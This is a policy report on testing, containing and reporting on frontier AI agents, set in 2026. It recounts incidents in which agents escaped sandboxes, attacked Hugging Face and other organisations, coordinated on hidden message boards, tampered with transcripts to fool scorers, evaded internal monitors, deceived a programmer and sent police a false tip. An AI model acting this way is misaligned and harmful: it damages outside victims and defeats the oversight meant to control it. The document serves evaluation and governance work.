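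Medical researchers pre-register their trials, which means they record what they will measure before a trial begins so that they can't pick a favourable measure afterwards. An AI evaluator could pre-register the tasks, the number of runs, the token budget, the treatment of cheating, and the result that would delay a release. The treatment of cheating alone moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to over 270. METR published every version, but a less careful evaluator could have published only one. The plan could stay sealed until after the test to keep the tasks secret. Pre-registration suits tests with a clear question, but it would not have helped anyone foresee the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators also need time to explore without a plan.

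Replication means that somebody else repeats the test. Anthropic and AISI roughly did this by accident when both simulated hacking exercises in which a model might attack outsiders. Both found Mythos 5 the worst of the Claude models by a wide margin, so that finding looks reliable. Their results for newer models differ widely. Opus 5 did severe harm in 31% of Anthropic's runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of AISI's. For Mythos 5.1, the figures are 33% and 0.3%.

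Some of this difference comes from the definitions. Anthropic counted a false identity as severe harm, for example, while AISI's figure covers only the last step of an attack. Anthropic's exercise also had no permitted solution. Even so, readers who saw only one of the two results would have formed very different ideas of the newer models depending on which one they saw. Outsiders can rarely run such comparisons, because they would need versions of the models without classifiers and access to the full chain of thought. Anthropic has at least published the Mythos 5 transcript, and AISI is sharing its own with METR.

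The most direct way to check whether a test works would be to use it to predict failures. Before a release, a developer would state how often it expects each kind of failure in the first month, and afterwards it would publish what happened. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was useful because it was specific enough to be proved wrong, which showed that the institute had underestimated the pace of progress. OpenAI is well placed to try this with behaviour, because it has the results on 54,000 simulated tasks and now monitors all external use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment. If a model with half as many flags in the simulation also had half as many in use, the simulation would deserve much more trust.

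### Whether testing can carry the weight

Many in the field doubt that tests before release can alone justify a release, and the testers largely agree. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of behaviour in use is an open research problem. Souly and colleagues conclude that sandboxing and monitoring are increasingly critical because a model's own alignment may not hold.

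Clean test runs can't show that a failure is rare enough for a system used by millions of people, and no number of tests covers a situation that nobody included. Better statistics would make claims about the results more accurate but wouldn't remove either limit. Tests can still give good reasons to hold a model back. A single successful attack proves that the attack is possible, and a rate of 29% in a simulation is ample reason to strengthen the safeguards, even if the rate in use turns out to be tiny. Tests are also a good way to compare two prompts or harnesses.

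Evidence that a failure is rare has to come largely from use. If a developer releases a model to a small group and sees no serious failure in 300,000 monitored tasks, it can rule out rates above one in 100,000 for that group's mix of work. The people in the group bear the risk, and so does anyone their agents affect. The method depends on the monitor, which may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When the company instructed Astra to commit certain kinds of sabotage, the model sometimes evaded the internal monitors.

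## When testing has to begin, and who may run it

Developers have usually placed their strictest checks just before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. This protects the public from a finished product but does little for the people a model can reach while its developer is still training and testing it.

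### Why a check before release comes too late

The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would never have faced a release check, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. OpenAI describes it as a prototype that a small number of staff used for research. The framework also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, whatever the plans for release. But that rule does not seem to have covered the research model in July either. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and when OpenAI warned in August that a model might be Critical, it meant Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models regulated under Californian and EU law, leaves a similar gap, because it covers models in external use but internal ones only in some cases.

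The behaviour had also started long before the test. On 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent in a training run was missing a file, guessed that it came from Hugging Face, and tried to find it with a user's exposed access token. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The company believes this came from other training in which agents were meant to cooperate. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had trained while the first board was in use. Anyone who had read the right transcripts in May would have seen most elements of the July attack on a much smaller scale.

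A test just before a launch also leaves the least time to fix anything. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, describes emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the attack, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes any security concern seriously.

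Release checks still stop some models. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to continue without asking permission. The decision spared customers a worse product, but it came after the model's training and testing, so it could not have prevented harm during either.

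### Four places for a check

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The research stage is worth splitting in two, because when testers measure a model's hacking capability, they switch off its safeguards and tell it to attack something.

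| Point of the check | What the developer can know | What it can't know yet | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run continues | How the latest saved copy behaves in its training tasks, and which tasks reward cheating | What further training will add | To continue, repair the tasks or go back to an earlier copy |
| Before capability tests | Training transcripts, the scores of earlier models, behaviour in simulated tests | The model's full ability | How much isolation and monitoring to use, and how many runs |
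| Before internal use | Test scores, and behaviour in the tests | Behaviour in long, real work with access to company systems | Which staff may use the model, and with what access |
| Before release | All of this, plus the record of internal use and tests of the finished product | Rare failures, and situations nobody tested | Whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards |

Correcting a problem during training can mean losing only a few days of work. In February Anthropic noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from a copy that had not learned these habits. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the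 environments for faults such as broken tasks. The company suspects that this work prevented more severe incidents. That may be true, but Mythos 5, which came later, still did far worse than Anthropic's other models when the company recreated its incidents.

A model needs a separate check before internal use because the safeguards change at that point. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs access to real systems, so the company has to rely more on the model's alignment and on controls in the product. The company therefore needs strong evidence of good behaviour before the first employee uses the model, which is well before any customer does.

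### The circularity

Developers test a model to find out how dangerous it is, but they need a rough idea of the danger beforehand to choose containment strong enough for a safe test. OpenAI did not have that in July. OpenAI wrote in its report that the old controls balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Containment failed during the test that could have corrected this understanding.

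Developers can get a rough idea in advance by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. They then only have to estimate how much more dangerous the model has become since the last copy. OpenAI did smaller-scale training and tests for a similar reason before its largest planned training run. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, a model three months newer than the last one will manage tasks about 1.8 times as long. An environment with a generous margin could allow for that if progress is smooth.

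Behaviour can change more abruptly. In July OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas a new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. An early copy can also be less capable than the finished model but worse behaved. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Testing checkpoints is useful, but each test needs containment too.

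A developer can also run propensity tests before capability tests, using simulations like AISI's hacking exercises, in which the agent never touches a real machine. If a model tries to attack outsiders in 60% of such runs, as Mythos 5 did, the developer knows to use its strongest containment. A clean result is much weaker evidence about how much containment the model needs, and more training may change it.

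Staged access limits the damage when the estimate is wrong. The developer begins with a few short, closely watched runs and adds more only if nothing goes wrong. The rule of three shows how far this can go, since *n* clean runs rule out only failure rates above 3/*n*. Suppose the next stage is *g* times as large, with *gn* runs. The number of failures that the evidence still allows in that stage is, on average, up to:

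*gn* × 3/*n* = 3*g*

Following 30 clean runs with a stage of 300 could therefore bring as many as 30 failures, and even a stage of 60 could bring six. The possible number of failures depends on how quickly the stages grow, not on the size of the first stage. Staging helps mostly because a tester who notices the first failure can stop before the second.

The remaining answer is to build containment for the worst plausible case, whatever the developer expects of the model. This doesn't require an accurate estimate of the model's ability, but somebody has to decide what the worst case is and check that the containment would withstand it. The check is dangerous if it uses a model strong enough to make the results informative. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of setting teams of agents on its rebuilt environment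 in September. The agents used unknown flaws and misconfigured services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to that account. Anthropic advises running such trials offline to guard against this danger.

Worst-case containment probably has to come first, since every other option involves running the model. The developer can then use tests of checkpoints and of propensity, followed by small numbers of runs, to find where it can safely relax containment. This order is expensive and reduces realism. OpenAI has accepted some of these drawbacks and now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

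### Safety cases before training continues

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify putting a system into use, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about both developing a model, including training it, and deploying it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's agents had learned some of their habits this way. The company treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards. New abilities appear at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do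 for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, a case would go through these steps:

1. The training team sets out its evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
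3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The last step would have mattered most in the summer. Any case for the May and June runs would have depended on the claim that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. Staff saw in late May that they could. Under the guidelines, that would have been a reason to pause.

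The weak point is that OpenAI would judge its own argument. The person who writes the dissent report and everyone with a veto work for the company, although 卜 reports that internal oversight bodies would see the case and auditors would have enough access to verify it. The guidelines also include responsibility for safety in senior leaders' performance reviews, which may help offset pressure to meet release dates. A veto is most useful when its holder can refuse a run without damaging their career. People outside the company cannot yet tell how often anyone will use a veto.

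The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports criticism of OpenAI's "iterative deployment" from David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's frontier launches before he resigned. Under this approach, OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge. Robinson wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI responds that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Robinson's case is strongest for training and testing, where a mistake can reach people who never chose to use the product. Some trial and error after release is hard to avoid, because only real use can show that a failure is rare.

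A company that waits for a good safety case may also fall behind one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's answer, a set of shared capability thresholds that no developer would cross without showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

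### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents, and most of it has started again.

| What stopped | How long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From late July | Gradually, one workload at a time; many involving Astra were still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes, by 18 August |
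| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic: its own hacking tests, and partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for its own, longer for partners' | Yes, by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Mostly; some were still paused on 31 August |

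*Path to Astra*, a post by OpenAI, gives 28 August as the date of the restart. Less than four weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again. The company had evidently ended the August pause before finding every way a model could get out.

OpenAI has published more of its reasons for the October restart. It repaired the flaws that its agents had found and improved its systems for monitoring and shutdown. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored.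 OpenAI told both organizations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither has verified this.

### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic restarted its partners' tests on new terms. Since 31 August, it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These apply in full when a partner runs hacking tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents. The partner has to isolate the environment, let the model try to escape from it first, check that each task has a solution, state the scope and monitor every run live. Customers who use models with their normal safeguards are exempt. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself, and it is preparing further practices for partners with access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

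The demands are reasonable, because all four of Anthropic's own incidents happened in a supplier's environment. They also make independent testing harder. A university group may have good ideas for tests but no staff to watch runs around the clock. Even a specialist may struggle with the schedule. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. If a hacking evaluator had the same amount of time, a long escape trial could use up much of the time meant for the test.

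If only well-secured organisations qualify, developers will probably keep using the same few testers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and METR among the outside bodies that have tested its models. A good reputation doesn't guarantee good containment, though. AISI is a government institute, and its AI agents still tried to deceive a real programmer. A small pool of testers also means that a fault at one can affect several developers, as happened with Irregular.

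Outsiders can find flaws that a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, studied its design and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two unknown flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

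Stricter rules could preserve much of this value if not every tester needed its own secure environment. A small group could write the tasks and have a qualified host run them. Propensity tests with simulated tools need much less containment than live hacking exercises, so more organisations could run them. Under either arrangement, the developer would still decide who gets the model.

### Embedded evaluators

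Another way round the problem is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and Anthropic committed itself to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators can use the developer's secure environment instead of building their own. They could also be present when a training run first shows signs of trouble, unlike an organisation that receives the model a week before release. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's research, includes a post that sets priorities for outside assessments throughout training, evaluation and deployment.

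Turning the pledges into contracts has taken longer. On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising agreements with outside assessors, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also used the statement to defend firing the three researchers. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers say they acted within their duties. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns, and outsiders can't judge who is right.

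Whatever the facts of the dispute, embedded evaluation depends partly on staff knowing what they may share. An evaluator inside a company learns a good deal from the people who work there, and they will say less if they are unsure. The contracts would need to state which information staff may give an evaluator without asking first, and protect those who give it. They should also specify whether the evaluator can see training transcripts, and whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

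Common rules could keep each developer from setting its own terms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for AI safety by early 2027, thezvi reports. If the body also approved evaluators, a small organisation could prove its security once instead of separately to each company. But the evaluators would be examining the founding companies' own models, so people outside the industry would need some say in the body's rules on access.

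## Reporting what went wrong in a test

When an agent under test breaks into somebody else's systems, the tester may be the only one able to find out. By the time Anthropic published an account of its first three incidents in July, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the break-in. They learned of it because Anthropic had searched its own records and decided to tell them.

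### Who needs to know what

The people affected need to know quickly what an agent touched and which passwords to replace, because a stolen password works until its owner changes it. They can wait for an explanation of why it happened. In the British case, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the technical traces of its model's malicious package. Early notice also lets victims meet their own obligations, since they can't report a breach they don't know about. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that holds personal data normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell its regulator.

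Authorities need enough detail to see whether cases at different companies are connected. Only Irregular could have noticed early on that its customers' cases were connected.

Other developers and evaluators need to know the cause, such as a wrong setting or a flaw in widely used software, but have little use for the victims' names. The public needs to know how much harm occurred and to see enough of the evidence to judge the company's explanation, because a later test may affect some of them.

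Some details should stay out of a public report, at least for a while. A description of an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and victims may not want to be named. Neither reason justifies a delay in telling victims or regulators what happened.

### From the event to the announcement

| Case (2026) | When it happened | When the tester found it | Notice to those affected | First public account | Who noticed first |
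|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | By 26 August | AISI |
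| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |
| Anthropic, misuse of websites | Before late September | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | 20–23 October | By 21 October | 21 October | After 26 October | Epoch AI |

Anthropic started notifying victims three days after it identified its first three incidents, and published three days after that. But the oldest of the three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. A reporting deadline that starts when the tester discovers an incident can't shorten the time before discovery. That would take better monitoring or a duty to search old records.

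Outsiders sometimes see the effects of a test without knowing the cause. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, describes a group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web. One member, Boyd, worked out which PyPI package Anthropic's model had uploaded. In a newspaper story, Hakan reports that a man from Vienna stopped the package, while Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems. Both accounts could be right if a person's report triggered the automatic removal. Before 30 July, anyone who came across the package had little reason to suspect an AI developer.

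### What one disclosure led to

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July brought at least five more cases to light, some of which might otherwise have stayed hidden. It prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. Its warning to Irregular led Irregular to tell OpenAI about a similar case, and Anthropic found a fourth incident while preparing for METR's review.

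That chain depended on companies choosing to look for incidents and then to disclose them. Google's case dates from May, but the public didn't hear of it until journalists reported it in September. Irregular has also said little. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Lahav published 11,000 words in August about the future of AI security without addressing what had gone wrong technically. In November he called the fix very straightforward and said his company had solved the problem on the day everything happened. The open connection had affected Anthropic's tests from January to July, so he must mean the day the testers learned of it. If the fix was that simple and is already in place, security is a weak reason for keeping the details private.

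Voluntary reports can also be wrong. When Anthropic withdrew its July claims about its models' beliefs, it explained that the first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly. It was right to publish quickly. The dates, the systems affected and the actions taken were mostly clear within a week, but finding the causes took more than a month of experiments. A first report could give those facts and leave the causes open. In its July post, Anthropic instead argued that its incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's, partly because its newest model had stopped by itself, though later tests suggested that the model had stopped by luck.

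In October Anthropic reported more incidents, which it considered less severe. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. Agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The harm was small, but a false witness statement can waste investigators' time or lead them to suspect an innocent person. Only the sender could have told the police that the tip came from a machine.

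*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that administration officials said on 9 October that AI companies must now notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. This requirement covers a wide range of cases, including all those in the table that involve American companies, but it rests on an announcement by officials. Statutes specify more precisely what a company has to report, but they cover a much narrower range of cases.

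### What the laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)
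2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception does not count.

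New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act uses a different definition. Developers may sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Events during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempts deception that a test was designed to elicit |
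| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly the same incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Broadly the same |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | Excludes testing before a model goes on the market, except in real-world conditions |
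| EU code of practice | The same incidents, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Covers the model's whole life |

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit California's first three categories. Nobody was hurt, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion. Whether it fits the fourth is arguable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and some succeeded in small ways. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, so the exemption for tests of deception probably would not apply. But the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The tampering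 would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

If the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI made its announcement before either date.

None of Anthropic's four incidents seems reportable in California. The agents broke into other organisations' systems, but Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or evade its oversight. The British case doesn't seem reportable there either. An agent invented people to deceive a programmer, one of the most deceptive acts of the summer, but California's fourth category covers only deception of the model's developer.

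The European rules come closer to requiring a report. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded real users' email addresses and chat histories. If any of those users were in the EU, a regulator might consider this a breach of data protection duties, and Anthropic would then have had 15 days under the code, until 8 August, to report it. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, for which a first report would have been due by 25 July.

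Both companies could reply that the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but this exception may not help a regulator much. It refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental leak from a sandbox. However, the exclusion would not cover every agent at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the unreleased research model, but the other 5% or so were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

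A report to an authority may also never reach the public. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. This confidentiality is reasonable where a report describes an unrepaired flaw, but it means a legal duty to report can't replace companies publishing their own findings.

The main weakness is that California's categories mostly require a death, an injury or a disaster. It's still unclear whether OpenAI had to report even the attack on Hugging Face to the state. A better rule for tests would require a report of any out-of-scope action against a real system or person, whatever the damage. That would produce more reports, many of them about minor incidents, so the rule could require a few lines on most cases and a full account of the serious ones.

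### Investigators from outside

Most information about these cases comes from the organisations responsible for them. The work of Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt at OpenAI is the main exception, and its terms show how much an outside investigation depends on the company being investigated.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the transcripts couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors and concluded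 that their data covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The extra days changed the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates covered, which excluded both the earlier message boards and the later attack on its own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. That question was fair and its answer was useful, but it also pointed towards a less damaging explanation. The agreement excluded the questions on which a company has the most to lose: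 how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how OpenAI had handled it.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it or do anything like Anthropic's reruns. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but the company answered their requests for data and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth.

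OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and it had not, except in the places marked in the text. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

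METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to read the transcripts. This is a weaker incentive than a fee because METR could not spend the value on anything else, but it could not have done the work in the time available without the free use.

The harder problem is that outside investigators need developers to invite them in after the next incident, so even honest investigators have reasons to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and the published report gives some support for that. It contradicts OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked and includes a good deal that is unflattering to the company. But readers can't tell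 which judgement calls would have gone differently without that concern.

### METR at Anthropic and AISI

The terms of METR's recent work at Anthropic have varied. Anthropic had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but not over the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was also free to say whether its main conclusions depended on redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

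The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment took 11 weeks and is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR initially has eight weeks for that investigation and needs Anthropic's agreement to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as long as METR needs. Staff may share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are considerably better than those at OpenAI, and a break-in should involve fewer trade secrets than the methods for building the next model. METR's findings on the incidents are still to come.

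AISI also plans a review by METR, but was still settling the scope when it announced this. In the meantime it has run its own investigation. AISI (2026) set out in October to explain how alignment failures had contributed to the incident, alongside the institute's work on security and monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the research, recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. Testers could then no longer leave a case out of their reports on those grounds. But AISI had opened the internet connection itself, and its investigation concentrated on the model.

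METR is thus the outside investigator at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. It knows the subject better than almost anyone, but it also tests the two companies' models and acknowledges that its work relies on good relations with them. A second or third investigator, paid from a common fund and able to start without an invitation, would make each investigator less dependent on any company's goodwill.

### How aviation does it

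Aviation has worked on the same problem for decades. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft accident happens must open an investigation whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators normally send out a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish the final one within a year, so they can state the facts before they settle on a cause.

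In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board brings in the airline and the manufacturer because they know the aircraft. These companies supply staff and data and may propose findings, but the Board decides the scope, cause and wording. The airline must also preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take charge. If these rules had applied in July, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained the data, but OpenAI would not have chosen the dates, and it would have had to preserve the research model so that investigators could test it.

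The rules also cover near misses. In aviation, a "serious incident" is one in which an accident was highly probable, even if nobody was hurt. AISI's case would count by that standard, since in several instances only an alert person stopped the agent from succeeding. For smaller events, pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. AI testing has nothing similar, although The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to have outsiders investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's findings. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major developers.

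The comparison has limits. A crash is hard to hide, while an agent's break-in may be visible only in the tester's logs. Investigators can also examine a recovered engine without revealing how to build a better one, which is harder with a frontier model. Both differences make it more important that someone other than the developer can demand the records.

### What a useful report contains

The EU's code of practice asks for the start and end of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, and an analysis of the root cause. It also asks for earlier near misses that may be connected. That is a good basis. The cases of 2026 suggest several more items for a report on a test:

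- the date of discovery and of each notice, and whether the tester, the victim or a bystander noticed first;
- the exact model version, the harness and prompt, the safeguards in force, and the internet access that the testers intended and the access that the agent really had;
- how many runs the test included and how many went out of scope, with the rule for counting them;
- what the agent tried to do as well as what it achieved, and whether a technical barrier or a person stopped it;
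- earlier warnings and what staff did about them;
- which records the tester searched, how it searched them, and which it left out;
- which fixes are finished and which are only planned;
- what the company or an outside party removed from the text, and whether the conclusions depend on it.

AISI comes close to this in a short report. It gives the number of runs for the two models, describes the failed attempts, admits that some of its prompts were faulty, and separates what it knows from what it is still investigating. OpenAI's chronology of its missed alerts is the best account of earlier warnings. Anthropic shared the most evidence, publishing almost the whole transcript of the Mythos 5 run so other researchers can check how it interpreted the model's reasoning.

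A report also needs a record of corrections. Anthropic added a dated note to its July post after getting the name of OpenAI's test wrong. Its more important corrections, about what the models had believed and how many incidents there were, appeared six weeks later in a separate post. Someone who reads only the first post will still see the uncorrected count of three incidents.

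## Who answers for harm done during a test

After an agent breaks into a company's systems, somebody has to pay for replacing passwords, looking for whatever the agent left behind and telling customers. Courts have almost never had to decide who. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In saying so, the company described how it fixes problems without accepting a legal duty to pay.

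### Who controlled what in the Anthropic case

| Party | What it controlled | What went wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model, the decision to run it without classifiers, the prompt, the review of its own transcripts | The prompt ruled out internet access that existed and set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Irregular | The environment, its network settings, the fictional company's name | The connection was open, and the name matched a real website |
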